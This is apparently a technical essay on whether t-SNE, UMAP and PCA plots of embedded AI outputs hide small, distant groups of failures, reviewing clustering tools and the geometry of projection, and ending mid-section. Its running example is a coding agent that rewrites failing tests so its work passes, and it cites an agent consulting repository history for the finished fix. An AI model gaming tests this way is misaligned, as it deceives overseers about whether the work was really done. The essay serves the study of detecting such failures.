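# Whether t-SNE and UMAP plots of AI model outputs hide small, distant groups of failures

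## From model outputs to a two-dimensional plot

t-SNE and UMAP are two widely used methods for drawing complicated data as a flat scatter plot. Biologists use them to sort cells, and scholars use them to map large collections of documents. People who evaluate AI systems use them to get an overview of what a model has written or done. A team collects thousands of outputs, more than anyone is going to read, and has a program turn each output into a long list of numbers. It then draws each list as a dot and looks for clumps of dots that turn out to be failures. Nobody has to know beforehand what the failures look like, which is the main attraction of the procedure. The main worry is that a small group of failures may be quite distinct in the long lists of numbers and yet not show up in the plot.

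### From text to numbers

An output may be a single answer, the transcript of a whole conversation, or one action of an agent, a model that works through a task by issuing commands. An embedding model converts the output into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. As Baidya (2026) describes in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, the model splits the text into short pieces called tokens, computes a list of numbers for each token using the surrounding tokens as context, and merges these lists into one, often by averaging. Training pushes texts of similar meaning towards similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings can be used to estimate how much their texts differ in meaning. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their magnitudes. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* lists clustering and outlier detection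 among the common uses of embeddings.

*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) covers 24 widely used models, whose embeddings range from 384 to 4,096 numbers. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Choi and Duerig (2026) announced a Google model whose embeddings have 3,072 numbers by default. The model accepts up to 8,192 tokens of text, so a longer transcript has to be cut or summarised first.

The embedding model's training determines which texts count as similar. Baidya gives the example of a model trained on paraphrases, which will not necessarily place a question near its correct answer. The same problem arises with failures, since two transcripts may lie close together because they share a subject, even if one shows honest work and the other shows cheating. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) met a version of this problem in *Hodoscope*, a paper on a tool for reviewing the actions of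 AI agents. Embedding the raw text of an action can group it with other actions on the same codebase, regardless of the agent's purpose. They therefore have a language model summarise the purpose of each action, and they embed the summary.

### An example with 5,000 outputs

Suppose a team has 5,000 outputs of a coding agent, each with an embedding of 3,072 numbers. In some of them, the agent rewrote a failing test instead of fixing its program, and nobody on the team suspects it. If there are 50 such outputs, a reviewer who reads 100 outputs at random has roughly a 64% chance of seeing at least one. The chance falls to 18% if there are 10, and to 2% if there is only one. Reading a sample will therefore often catch the group of 50 but usually miss the smaller ones, and a plot of all 5,000 outputs seems to offer a better way to find them.

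Suppose also that the failures are distinct in full dimension, meaning across all 3,072 numbers. The 50 or 10 failures then form a compact group, closer to one another than to any other output. The single failure is isolated, far from all other outputs. The remaining outputs, at least 4,950 of them, are the majority. Real failures may not be so distinct, but this assumption lets us isolate the plot's effect on them.

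These group sizes are realistic. Zhong and colleagues looked at 4,006 actions by one coding agent. In 79 of them (2.0%), the agent called up a repository's version history, where it could find the finished fix. These 79 actions formed a prominent cluster in the t-SNE plot that a person could identify in minutes. The tool helped reviewers by shading the regions of the plot where one agent's actions are more common than those of other agents, and the cluster lay in such a region.

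### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

The 5,000 embeddings contain about 15 million numbers. A plot has room for only two per output, or 10,000 in all, so the projection, the step that gives each embedding its position on the plot, has to discard nearly all the information, and projection methods differ in what they keep. (Much of the literature also calls the resulting plot an embedding.) Some arrangements of points cannot be reproduced in two dimensions. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) point out in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* that eleven points in ten dimensions can all be equally far from one another; in two dimensions, at most three can.

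Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of the methods in common use. It finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and plots each output by its position along these two. The plot leaves out any variation along other directions, which can be nearly all of the variation in text embeddings. When de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, the first two directions accounted for 6.6% of the variance.

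t-SNE, the method that van der Maaten and Hinton introduced, starts from neighbours. For each output it works out which other outputs are nearest in full dimension, and then shifts the dots about the page until near neighbours in full dimension are, as far as possible, near neighbours in the plot. It puts much less weight on how far apart the other dots end up.

McInnes, Healy and Melville presented UMAP, a close relative of t-SNE, ten years after t-SNE in *UMAP* (2018). It links each output to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and then lays out the resulting network, with linked dots pulling together and other dots pushing apart. According to de Bodt and colleagues, the pull is stronger than in t-SNE and the clumps are tighter. The user chooses the number of neighbours, and McInnes and colleagues warn that features on a smaller scale than that number will be lost, so a group of 10 is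 at risk when the number is larger than 10.

### Clustering

A person can look for clusters in a plot by eye, but a clustering algorithm groups points using the distances between them and does not need a plot. In k-means, the user chooses the number of groups and the algorithm places one centre for each. It then repeatedly assigns every point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its points, until the groups stop changing. Density-based methods, such as DBSCAN and HDBSCAN, treat crowded regions as clusters and label the remaining points as noise. Graph-based methods link similar points, then divide the resulting network into groups that have many links within them and few to other groups.

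Recent work on AI failures uses more than one family of grouping methods. *FailureScope* (2026) applies HDBSCAN to UMAP output to group tasks on which language models fail. *ProbeAgent* (2026) builds a graph of an agent's failures, linking the pairs that pass a selection step. Chains of these links can join failures that have little in common, so the method also checks the similarity of each group as a whole.

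### Three ways to miss a failure

The projection may lay the failures on top of the majority or inside it. PCA does this whenever a group differs from the rest along some direction other than the first two. De Bodt and colleagues give a case from genetics, a PCA plot of 3,450 human genotypes in which one set of points overlapped with others on the page and separated from them only along the third direction. If this happens to the 50 failures, their dots lie scattered among thousands of others, and no amount of staring at the plot will bring them out, because the difference is no longer in it. (Dots can also vanish for the duller reason that the plotting software has painted other dots over them.)

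The projection can also separate the group from the majority without showing how distant it is. De Bodt and colleagues caution that the distance between two clusters in a t-SNE or UMAP plot does not indicate the distance between them in the original high-dimensional space. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* and confirmed that analysts nonetheless treat distance on the plot as meaningful. The 50 failures might form their own cluster among thirty clusters of ordinary outputs, with nothing to mark it as the most unusual. A reviewer who opens a few outputs from every cluster will find the failures anyway, but one who opens only the clusters at the edge of the plot, expecting odd outputs to lie far out, may well miss them.

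The group may also be visible in the plot but go unnoticed. In a well-known psychology experiment, people count the passes in a film of a ball game, and half of them fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the players. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, applied the idea to data by giving students an invented dataset of 1,786 people's body mass index and step count for one day. A plot of one against the other shows a waving gorilla. Some students had three hypotheses to test, and the others only had to say what they concluded from the data. The students without hypotheses were much more likely to find the gorilla (an odds ratio of 4.8), though the comparison included only 33 students. In a reply, *The data-hypothesis relationship*, critics doubted that finding an irrelevant gorilla has much to do with making a scientific discovery.

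The result also calls for caution because the students with hypotheses very often never drew the plot. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people should plot their data than that they overlook what a plot shows. The film is better evidence that people miss things in plain view. A reviewer who opens the plot to check something else, such as whether the agent's longest transcripts have a common cause, is in much the same position as the people counting passes, except that a single failure is harder to notice than the gorilla because it is only one dot in 5,000.

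### Why people still look

De Bodt and colleagues, who wrote their review after a 2024 seminar of specialists, know these faults well but still defend the plots. They regard a plot as a source of hypotheses and quote the statistician John Tukey: "the picture-examining eye is the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". In their own plots, they had found clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts and a common precursor of two cell types. Plots have also revealed wrong labels and duplicate samples, errors that few people would think to test for.

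In *The landscape of biomedical research*, González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) converted the abstracts of 21 million papers into embeddings of 768 numbers each and plotted them with t-SNE. They coloured the 11,756 papers that PubMed marks as retracted, and the coloured dots gathered in a few areas, notably research on cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNA. These areas are known targets of paper mills, organisations that produce fraudulent papers for sale. In one small region, 45 of 422 papers had been retracted, against fewer than one in a thousand overall. They picked 25 unretracted papers from that region at random and found similar titles, structures and figures, which are common marks of a paper mill. A second database that later became public contained another 3,572 retractions, most of them in the same areas.

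The find is impressive, but the retracted papers never stood out as a separate island. Their concentration appeared when the authors coloured the dots by retraction status, which they already knew. A team with 5,000 outputs could similarly colour its plot by pass and fail, but that wouldn't reveal the failures in the example, since an agent that rewrites the test gets a pass.

The same plot was also unreliable at close range, with a neighbour recall of only 6.2%. Neighbour recall is the share of a paper's nearest neighbours in the full embeddings that are still its nearest neighbours in the plot. González-Márquez and colleagues therefore checked the plot against the full embeddings. COVID-19 papers formed an island in the middle of the plot, which suggested that this literature was unusually isolated. The full embeddings confirmed this, with COVID-19 papers making up 80.6% of the nearest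 neighbours of other COVID-19 papers, while the equivalent figure for HIV/AIDS papers was 63.9%.

Critics have compared such plots to art and to reading tea leaves. De Bodt and colleagues answer that a plot should never settle a question and that anyone who finds a pattern in one must test it independently. This is a good answer for patterns that appear, but a team that sees no clump of failures has nothing to test and still cannot conclude that there are no failures. We also cannot estimate from the list of successful finds how often a plot leaves out a group that is really there.

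### Whether to cluster first

One remedy is to have a program find groups before plotting, then colour the dots by group. The 50 failures would then have their own colour even if the projection had scattered them over the majority. The practical questions are whether this works better than finding groups by eye, and how many dimensions the program should use. It could use all 3,072, a reduction to five or ten, or the plot's two coordinates.

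De Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering on the two plot coordinates, because the algorithm will pick up the plot's distortions along with the data. They usually prefer to cluster higher-dimensional data, but concede that this may be hard in the original space. They call some recent results with five to ten dimensions promising, but want more benchmarks and theory before anyone relies on them.

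Clustering also requires subjective choices, and de Bodt and colleagues argue that it may distort the data even more than a plot does, since it typically forces continuous variation into separate groups. K-means with too few clusters can group the 50 failures with part of the majority, and a density-based method will label the 10 as noise if its minimum cluster size is too high.

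## Whether failures form a group in the embedding at all

The example of the 5,000 coding outputs assumed that the 50 failures lie close together in the full-dimensional embedding and separate from everything else, but real failures often don't. If the embedding scatters them among ordinary outputs, they form no group that a projection could hide, and changing the plot or clustering algorithm won't reveal one. An evaluator who sees no clump of failures should therefore check the embedding before concluding that t-SNE or UMAP hid it.

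### Topic and wording

A general embedding model can place a wrong answer close to a right one and far from another failure of the same kind. If a right and a wrong answer to the same algebra question differ only in a minus sign, the model gives them nearly the same embedding because nearly all their words are the same. A wrong answer to a chemistry question lands far from both because it shares few words with them, even if it contains the same minus sign error.

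Long transcripts make this worse. In the example, the agent's change to the failing test might take up 100 tokens of an 8,000-token transcript. If the embedding model averages over tokens, those 100 contribute just over 1% of the average. Most of the rest comes from the codebase, the programming language and the agent's usual phrasing. The influence of the 100 tokens may be somewhat larger than 1%, since the numbers for each token also depend on its context.

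*ProbeAgent*, which groups the failures of AI agents by cause, compares the embeddings of 12 failures that people had sorted into three kinds. The average cosine similarity was 0.704 between failures of the same kind and 0.656 between failures of different kinds. Twelve failures are too few for a firm estimate, but the difference of 0.048 is small, especially since the embedded texts already described what went wrong. Embeddings of raw transcripts would presumably separate the kinds even less.

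The method then subtracts the average embedding from each one, which removes what all descriptions of agent failures have in common, and rescales the result to unit length. The two averages become 0.027 and -0.135, a difference of 0.162. Most of this apparent gain is a change of scale. When the average similarity is near 0.67, subtracting the shared part leaves vectors a little more than half as long as before. Rescaling them to unit length multiplies every difference in similarity by about three, including differences unrelated to the kind of failure. This makes it easier to set a threshold, but it may barely change which failures are nearest to each other.

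### Adding a description of the error

One remedy is to embed a description of the error along with the question. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that writes new test questions for a language model, checks its answers against verified ones and sorts the failures into recurring kinds. The paper argues that embeddings of the question alone cluster by topic and so mix different errors made on the same task. For each failure, a second language model therefore compares the wrong answer with the correct one and describes the mismatch. The tool appends this description to the question, embeds the combined text and clusters the embeddings with HDBSCAN.

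Failures from different subjects can now move closer together if their descriptions are alike. But the text still includes the question, and topic shows in the results. In their UMAP plot of failures, Huang and colleagues highlight groups about nuclear dynamics and hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy. Grouping by topic makes sense for failures that come from missing knowledge, but it does not help identify a reasoning error that recurs across subjects.

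HDBSCAN also labelled 32% to 51% of the failures as noise, depending on the model tested. Two earlier methods left more failures as noise (61% and 77%, compared with 37%) on the only model tested with all three methods. Each method generated its own questions, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the embedding.

Even when the embedded texts describe errors, they may not group by type of error. In the robotics paper *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) used a model to explain each failure in videos of failed kitchen tasks. They then ran the explanations through BERTopic, which embeds and clusters texts. One cluster of 12 explanations had "bread", "slice" and "toaster" among its keywords, and another of 41 had "water", "mug" and "pot". The clusters seem to follow the objects in the kitchen, although every text explained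 a failure. Their own method skips the embedding and uses a language model to propose categories from the explanations, such as failures of grip or wrong choices of tool.

The descriptions can also be wrong. In the same work, the explanation agreed with an expert's in 76% of simulated videos and 57% of real ones, as judged by a language model. A failure with the wrong explanation is likely to end up in the wrong group.

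The more serious obstacle in the example is that someone or something must already know that the output failed. The agent that rewrites a test is marked as passing, so there is no mismatch to describe. Hodoscope avoids the need for a verdict by summarising every action before embedding it, but the summary has to include the detail that reveals the failure. A summary such as "Resolves the failing test" would fit both the rewritten test and an honest repair.

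### Adding the pattern of passes and failures

*FailureScope* groups tasks by which models fail them, rather than grouping the models' outputs. The reasoning is that two tasks probably demand the same ability if the same models fail both, however different their wording. The analysis covers 1,253 benchmark tasks that at least one of four leading models failed. Each task has an embedding of its text and a second vector that records whether each of 18 models passed. The method scales both vectors to length 1, multiplies the text embedding by a weight α and the pass record by 1 − α, and joins them end to end.

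The chosen weight is 0.1. Squared distances add across the joined lists, so the squared distance between two tasks is 0.01 times the squared distance between their texts plus 0.81 times the squared distance between their pass/fail patterns. The text therefore counts for 1/81 as much as the pattern and mainly separates tasks with similar patterns.

*FailureScope* judges the resulting clusters partly by their silhouette score. For each point, let *a* be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and *b* the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, and the silhouette score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters, near 0 for overlapping clusters, and negative if points tend to be closer to another cluster than to their own.

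| Weight of the text (α) | Silhouette score | Clusters | Clusters spanning several benchmarks | Tasks left as noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pass/fail only) | 0.21 | 16 | 81.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 0.119 | 25 | 86.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 14 | 78.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 12 | 66.7% | 26.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 8 | 25.0% | 16.4% |
| 1 (text only) | 0.09 | 15 | 40.0% | 45.2% |

With text alone, 60% of the clusters stay within a single benchmark and nearly half the tasks belong to no cluster, as one would expect if the embedding mostly encodes topic and wording. Adding the pass/fail patterns clearly changes which tasks cluster together. The weight of 0.1 is harder to justify because, according to the paper, it was chosen by silhouette score, yet 0.3 scores more than twice as high. However, 0.1 leaves the fewest tasks unclustered and produces the most clusters that span several benchmarks,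 which may be better reasons to choose it.

A silhouette score of 0.119 is low, but *FailureScope* supports it with a permutation test. The test keeps the cluster labels fixed and shuffles each model's passes and failures among the tasks. This preserves each model's overall pass rate but removes any tendency of models to fail the same tasks. In 1,000 shuffles, the score averaged -0.085 and never reached the unshuffled data's 0.140 (which differs slightly from 0.119 because it comes from a rerun).

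This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm fitted the clusters to the unshuffled data. A clustering algorithm will find some accidental clumps even in pure noise. Shuffling breaks up those clumps but leaves the cluster labels unchanged, so noise could pass the same test. A fairer test would cluster each shuffled dataset again and compare the scores. *FailureScope* rejects this as too computationally demanding for 1,000 shuffles, but even 100 would have been informative.

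Missing results can also make the silhouette score misleading. Twelve of the models had no results on three of the six benchmarks, and the method fills each gap with the model's average. Filling the gaps with zeros instead raises the score from 0.119 to 0.774. Tasks with the same gaps then share a block of identical entries, so the tight clusters probably reflect which results are missing more than which models failed.

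In a check of an earlier version with 15 clusters, a language model read ten tasks from each cluster and judged whether they matched its label. It accepted 93.3% of the tasks in the arithmetic clusters but only 54.7% overall. The method seems to recover some real groups along with others that are hard to interpret. It also needs many models' results on the same tasks, and it would record the rewritten tests in the example as passes.

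### Comparing failures in pairs

*ProbeAgent* keeps the embedding but uses a language model to decide the doubtful cases. It starts from an explanation of each failure and embeds a text that combines a summary, the cause, the correct action, the condition that triggered the error and the stage of the task. A language model then judges, for a sample of pairs, whether both failures arose in the same way. The method uses these judgments to set two similarity thresholds. At least 90% of the sampled pairs above the upper threshold must be the same kind of failure, and at least 98% of those below the lower threshold must be different kinds.

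The method links all pairs above the upper threshold and none below the lower one. Between the two, it pairs each failure with its 15 nearest neighbours and links the pairs that the language model accepts. A final check splits groups whose members are not similar enough overall.

Sending pairs to the judge makes little difference to the measured result. On 961 failures, the full method sent it 7,449 pairs and reached 91.8% agreement on failures held back for testing. A version with one fixed threshold and no pairs sent to the judge reached 92.1%. Agreement is the share of held-back failures whose assigned group the same judge confirmed, excluding failures that matched no group. Even so, the comparison suggests that once the text describes the cause, the grouping depends mostly on similarity between embeddings. Removing the final check on whole groups had a much larger effect. Agreement fell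 to 78.0%, and 650 of the 961 failures merged into one group.

Two annotators found the groups that *ProbeAgent* formed fairly accurate. When they compared 30 failures with group descriptions, they accepted 90.0% of the descriptions of the failures' own groups and rejected 83.3% of those taken from similar groups. But of the 565 groups formed from 1,244 failures, 361 (64%) contained a single failure, and the largest contained 15. A stricter setting raised the share of single-failure groups to 75%.

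These figures partly reflect how finely the method divides failures. A conventional scheme with eight categories put 264 of the 961 failures under "incomplete", and *ProbeAgent* divided those 264 into 163 groups. An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as one kind of failure before asking whether it forms a group in the embedding. At the finer level, many failures may well be isolated outputs even before projection.

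### A t-SNE plot of failures

*FAILURE-DRIVEN WORKFLOW REFINEMENT* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) includes a t-SNE plot that seems to offer direct evidence that an embedding groups failures by kind. The plot compares failures from CE-Graph, a system that repairs multi-step workflows built from language models, with those from an older system, AFlow. Each failure is represented by the step at which it occurred and an embedding of a short error message. CE-Graph's failures form separate clusters with labels such as "API Misuse" and "Calculation Errors", while AFlow's overlap. The silhouette scores are 0.42 for CE-Graph and 0.11 for AFlow.

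The two panels show failures of different systems, so we cannot tell from them which representation groups failures better. AFlow may fail in more varied ways. The representation itself may also produce islands. It records the workflow step as a list of zeros with a single one, which puts any two different steps 1.41 apart. If the message embeddings have length 1 and a typical similarity of 0.67, as in the small *ProbeAgent* sample, two messages are only about 0.8 apart. The islands could then mostly correspond to workflow steps.

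The scores themselves should not count as evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite a table as their source, but that table reports how well workflows transfer between datasets. A note on the table describes CE-Graph's results as "target projections" that "must be replaced with real experimental data".

If the plot is sound, clear islands would be a good reason to read the failures in each one together. But because the plot contains no successes, it cannot show whether the failures would form separate groups among mostly ordinary outputs, which is what matters to an evaluator who doesn't yet know which outputs failed. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that embeddings may blur distinct kinds of failure, and that concentrating on the largest clusters may miss rare but catastrophic errors.

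### Testing the embedding on known failures

An evaluator can test the embedding without drawing anything. The test needs some known failures of one kind, mixed in with the ordinary outputs:

1. For each known failure, find its *k* nearest neighbours in full dimension among all the other outputs.
2. Count how many of those neighbours are failures of the same kind.
3. Average over the known failures and compare the resulting share with the base rate, the share expected if the embedding took no account of the failure.

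Suppose 50 of the 5,000 outputs are known failures of one kind, and *k* is 10. For each failure, 49 of the other 4,999 outputs are failures of the same kind, so the base rate is 49/4,999, or about 1%. The 50 failures' neighbour lists have 500 entries in total, and about five of those would be other failures by chance.

If the count is 6, the embedding has not grouped the failures, and the team should change what it embeds. If the count is 400, or 80%, most failures have mainly other failures as neighbours, so if a plot shows no group, the projection has hidden it. A count of 60, or 12%, is twelve times the base rate, so the embedding has picked up something, but on average almost nine of a failure's ten nearest neighbours are still ordinary outputs. A method that builds its plot from neighbour lists is unlikely to draw such failures as a separate clump.

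The average can also hide a split. If 25 failures form a tight group and the other 25 are scattered, the share comes out near 50%, which describes neither half. The count for each failure would show the difference. *k* should stay below the number of known failures, because each member of a group of 10 can have at most nine neighbors from that group.

Topic alone can produce a high share of failures among a failure's neighbours. Suppose all 50 failures come from one codebase that accounts for 200 of the 5,000 outputs, and the embedding groups outputs by codebase but does not separate rewritten tests from honest repairs. Each failure's neighbours then come from the other 199 outputs on that codebase, of which 49 are failures. The share is about 25%, or 25 times the base rate, so 25% is the right baseline in this case. More generally, the evaluator can shuffle the failure labels among outputs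 on the same task or codebase, recalculate the share many times, and check whether the real share is clearly higher. Excluding neighbours from the same task also helps when there are several attempts at each task.

The same test can compare different texts for each output, such as the raw transcript, a summary of each action, or the transcript with a reviewer's comments. The summariser or reviewer should not know which outputs are failures, or the test will measure how well the embedding captures that knowledge from what they wrote.

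A team with no known failures can plant some, for instance by instructing an agent to rewrite tests on 50 varied tasks. The instruction must stay out of the embedded text, because 50 copies of it would make the transcripts' embeddings more similar. Planted failures may still be more alike than natural ones, so a high share is weaker evidence than a low one. The test also can't cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, though good results on several unrelated kinds are some reason to expect the embedding to group others.

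## Why two dimensions can lay a distant group over the majority

A projection can hide a group of failures that the embedding keeps together. PCA is the easiest method to start with because a short calculation predicts which groups it will hide. It keeps the two directions along which the outputs vary most, and a small group adds little to that variation, even if its outputs are very unusual. PCA can therefore drop the direction that separates the group from the majority.

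### How much variance a small group adds

PCA ranks directions by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and plots the top two. Suppose the failures differ from the majority along one axis only. Let the unit of length be the standard deviation of ordinary outputs along that axis, so that their variance there is 1. The failures have the same spread, make up a fraction *p* of all outputs, and have their centre at a distance *L* from the majority's centre. The overall mean then lies *pL* from the majority's centre and (1 − *p*)*L* from the failures' centre. Squaring these two distances and weighting them by group size gives the variance that the displacement adds:

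(1 − *p*)(*pL*)² + *p*((1 − *p*)*L*)² = *p*(1 − *p*)*L*²

With 50 failures among 5,000 outputs, *p* is 0.01. If the failures lie 10 standard deviations out, a histogram along this axis would show them as a separate bump beyond a wide gap. But they add only 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99 to the variance along the axis, bringing it to 1.99. PCA leaves the axis out of the plot whenever two other directions have a variance above 1.99, or a standard deviation above 1.41. Two of the 3,071 other directions will usually exceed that, because some reflect large differences such as the programming language or the codebase. Along those two directions the failures are spread like ordinary outputs, so their dots are scattered over the majority's.

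| Size of the group among 5,000 outputs | Variance along its axis if *L* = 10 | Variance along its axis if *L* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 26.0 | 226.0 |
| 50 | 1.99 | 9.91 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.18 |

PCA reveals groups that are extreme enough. At 30 standard deviations, the 50 failures add 8.9 to the variance along their axis, and the plot omits that axis only if two other directions each have more than three times its ordinary standard deviation. The added variance also depends heavily on the group's size. At a distance of 10, half the outputs would add 25 times as much variance as the 50 failures do, while a single output adds very little even at 30.

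In *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering*, Dong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain the same effect by counting pairs. The variances that PCA uses depend only on the differences between pairs of points, and a pair from the same cluster carries no information about where the cluster centres are. In the example there are about 12.5 million pairs, and only 247,500 (2%) join a failure to an ordinary output. Nearly all the rest join two ordinary outputs, so PCA mostly describes how ordinary outputs differ from one another.

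Their remedy is to drop the pairs of points that are close together and run the calculation on the distant pairs, which are more likely to contain points from different clusters. They prove that this helps when one cluster dominates, but the proof assumes that each cluster spreads equally in every direction. The advantage is also greatest when the points far outnumber the dimensions, which is not the case for a team with 5,000 outputs and 3,072 dimensions. Dong and colleagues also point out that a method can have a low average error rate and still miss a small cluster completely. For example, assigning all 50 failures among the 5,000 outputs to the majority gives an error rate of just 1%.

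### Groups that are distinct in every sense

The example with *L* = 10 is open to an objection if the outputs also have a standard deviation of 1 along each of the other 3,071 axes. Two ordinary outputs are then typically 78.4 apart, compared with 79.0 for a failure and an ordinary output. The difference is so small that the failures would do badly on the neighbour test from the previous section. They are distinct along one axis but not a compact group, so it seems unfair to blame the projection for hiding them.

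PCA might also lose a group that passes the neighbour test. Let *T* be the total variance of ordinary outputs, summed over all directions. The average squared distance is 2*T* between two outputs from the same group and 2*T* + *L*² between a failure and an ordinary output. If *L*² = 2*T*, failures are about 1.41 times as far from ordinary outputs as from one another. In thousands of dimensions, where distances within a group tend to be nearly equal, this separates the groups very clearly. The 50 failures then add 0.0099 × 2*T*, or about 2% of the total variance.

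Whether 2% of the variance is enough depends on how much the second-ranked direction holds. In the Wikipedia example from de Bodt and colleagues, the first two directions held 6.6%, so the second held at most 3.3%. Suppose it held 3% in the team's data. The 50 failures would then not appear as a separate group in the plot, unless ordinary outputs already varied a good deal along the axis that separates them from the failures. Without that variation, the failures would have to be about 1.6 times as far from ordinary outputs as from one another to appear separately. A group of 10 would have to be about three times as far. If embeddings have length 1 and two outputs from the same group are typically 0.8 apart, as in the previous section, that would be a distance of 2.4. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so no group of 10 could be far enough away.

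A low percentage does not prove that a plot is hiding anything, since the missing variance could be noise. In the Wikipedia data it clearly wasn't all noise. The PCA plot was a blur, while t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same embeddings had clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics. The share also varies greatly between kinds of data. For the human genotypes it was 5.8%, but for two collections of brain cells it was 49.1% and 48.9%, and in one of these the PCA plot clearly separated three major classes of cell. (De Bodt and colleagues had already reduced the cell data to 50 dimensions with PCA, so the two high figures are shares of what remained.)

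Many teams run PCA in this way before applying t-SNE or UMAP. De Bodt and colleagues warn that this can change the plot if PCA discards much of the variance. The calculation above suggests that keeping 50 dimensions is much safer than keeping two. If the 50 failures account for 2% of the variance, at most about 50 directions can each hold that much, so PCA will almost certainly keep their axis. Ten failures at the same distance account for only 0.4%, and as many as 250 directions could in principle each hold that much.

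### Other ways for PCA to lose a group

A group can disappear because clusters are elongated, as well as because it is small. Dasgupta (2013), in *Experiments with Random Projection*, generated five highly elongated clusters in 100 dimensions, each with a spread up to 1,000 times as large in one direction as in another. Even with ten dimensions, PCA "virtually collapses all the clusters into one", because it picks the directions in which single clusters are long instead of the directions that separate them. The majority of agent transcripts could well form an elongated cluster like this, for instance if their embeddings vary strongly with transcript length.

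Dasgupta also describes an arrangement in which PCA must fail even though all the clusters are round. The clusters sit in pairs on opposite sides of the origin, with a separate axis for each pair. Dropping any axis puts the two clusters of its pair on top of each other, so PCA cannot separate even six clusters on three axes in a two-dimensional plot. Dasgupta concedes that such a symmetrical arrangement is unlikely in practice and regards elongated clusters as the more serious problem.

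An analyst can also plot later directions in pairs, which de Bodt and colleagues note is common. This works if the failures' axis ranks third or fourth, but it may rank much lower. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) recounts an example that Chang published in 1983, with two clusters in 15 dimensions. The first two directions show no clustering, and one needs the first and the last to see it. Plotting all 105 pairs of 15 directions is tedious but possible, whereas 3,072 directions make 4.7 million pairs.

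Random projection chooses its directions without looking at the data, so it avoids the bias towards variance. In Dasgupta's experiment, it kept elongated clusters apart where PCA did not. But it doesn't solve the problem for a flat plot, because it needs more than two dimensions. Dasgupta found that about 10 ln *k* dimensions work well for *k* clusters, or about 23 for ten clusters.

### The crowding problem

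PCA can only show the data from a fixed angle. t-SNE and UMAP can place each dot anywhere, so they can separate groups that overlap from every angle, but they still have to fit all the dots into two dimensions.

Van der Maaten and Hinton call the shortage of space the crowding problem. The volume of a ball in *m* dimensions grows as the *m*-th power of its radius, so doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by 4 and the volume of a ten-dimensional ball by 1,024. If outputs fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly around some central output, 99.9% of them are more than half a radius away from it, compared with 75% in a disc. A plot that draws the nearest outputs at the right distance has too little room for the many moderately distant ones, so they end up much too far out. In SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, each of these displaced dots exerted a weak pull towards the centre. There were so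 many that their combined pull squeezed the dots in the middle together and closed the gaps between clusters.

Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, give an example that lets us measure the shortage of room. They generated 5,000 points in ten dimensions, in ten round, well-separated clusters with every pair equally far apart. In the PCA plot the clusters overlapped heavily. The paper's own method finds the clusters first, projects each one separately and then arranges them on the page. When set to keep the original distances between clusters, it placed them in a ring with a radius of 4.40 and thus a circumference of 27.6. The clusters had an average diameter of 7.32 on the page, so the ring had room for about four, and the ten overlapped.

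When Coda and colleagues doubled the target distances between clusters, almost all the overlap disappeared. t-SNE also separated the clusters, using a different method that also stretches moderate distances. In both cases, making the clusters visible meant losing the original distances. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) shows a similar contrast between PCA and t-SNE for ten clusters of 100 points each, so crowding does not depend on any cluster being rare.

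In the example, the team's 50 failures have to share the plot with every other group in the data. A single round mass of ordinary outputs would leave plenty of room beside it. But if the ordinary outputs form thirty groups, one for each codebase, all about equally far from one another and from the failures, no flat arrangement can preserve those distances. A method that tries to preserve them will make some groups overlap, possibly including the failures.

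### A limit on every projection

A better algorithm might find a better compromise, but it could not remove the shortage of space. Li and Mossel prove this with a simple counting argument that applies to any projection. Dividing a plot of 5,000 dots into a 22 by 22 grid gives 484 squares. At most 484 dots can have a square to themselves, so at least 4,516, or 90%, must share one. Two dots in the same square are at most 6.4% of the plot's width apart.

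This is harmless if the dots that share a square belong together. Li and Mossel consider points scattered at random over a high-dimensional sphere, none of which belong together. In 3,072 dimensions, practically all pairs of such points are about 1.4 times the sphere's radius apart, and no point has a close neighbour, but any plot of them will show close neighbours for nearly every point. Real embeddings are not scattered like this, and many of their dots belong close together, but the argument still applies to any isolated outputs in the data. If there are more of these than the plot has room for, some must land beside outputs they don't resemble.

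Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask how many dimensions a projection needs if it only has to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours apart. This is a much weaker demand than keeping distances, and it is the usual defence of t-SNE and UMAP. They treat the data as a network of *n* points with a link between each pair of neighbours. A projection preserves the network at level α if there is some distance *r* such that

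- any two neighbours are less than *r* apart in the projection, and
- any two non-neighbours are at least α*r* apart.

If α is 1, linking all dots less than *r* apart would recover the whole network from the plot. If α is below 1, some non-neighbours may be closer together than some neighbours. If α is 2 or more, the task is impossible except in trivial cases.

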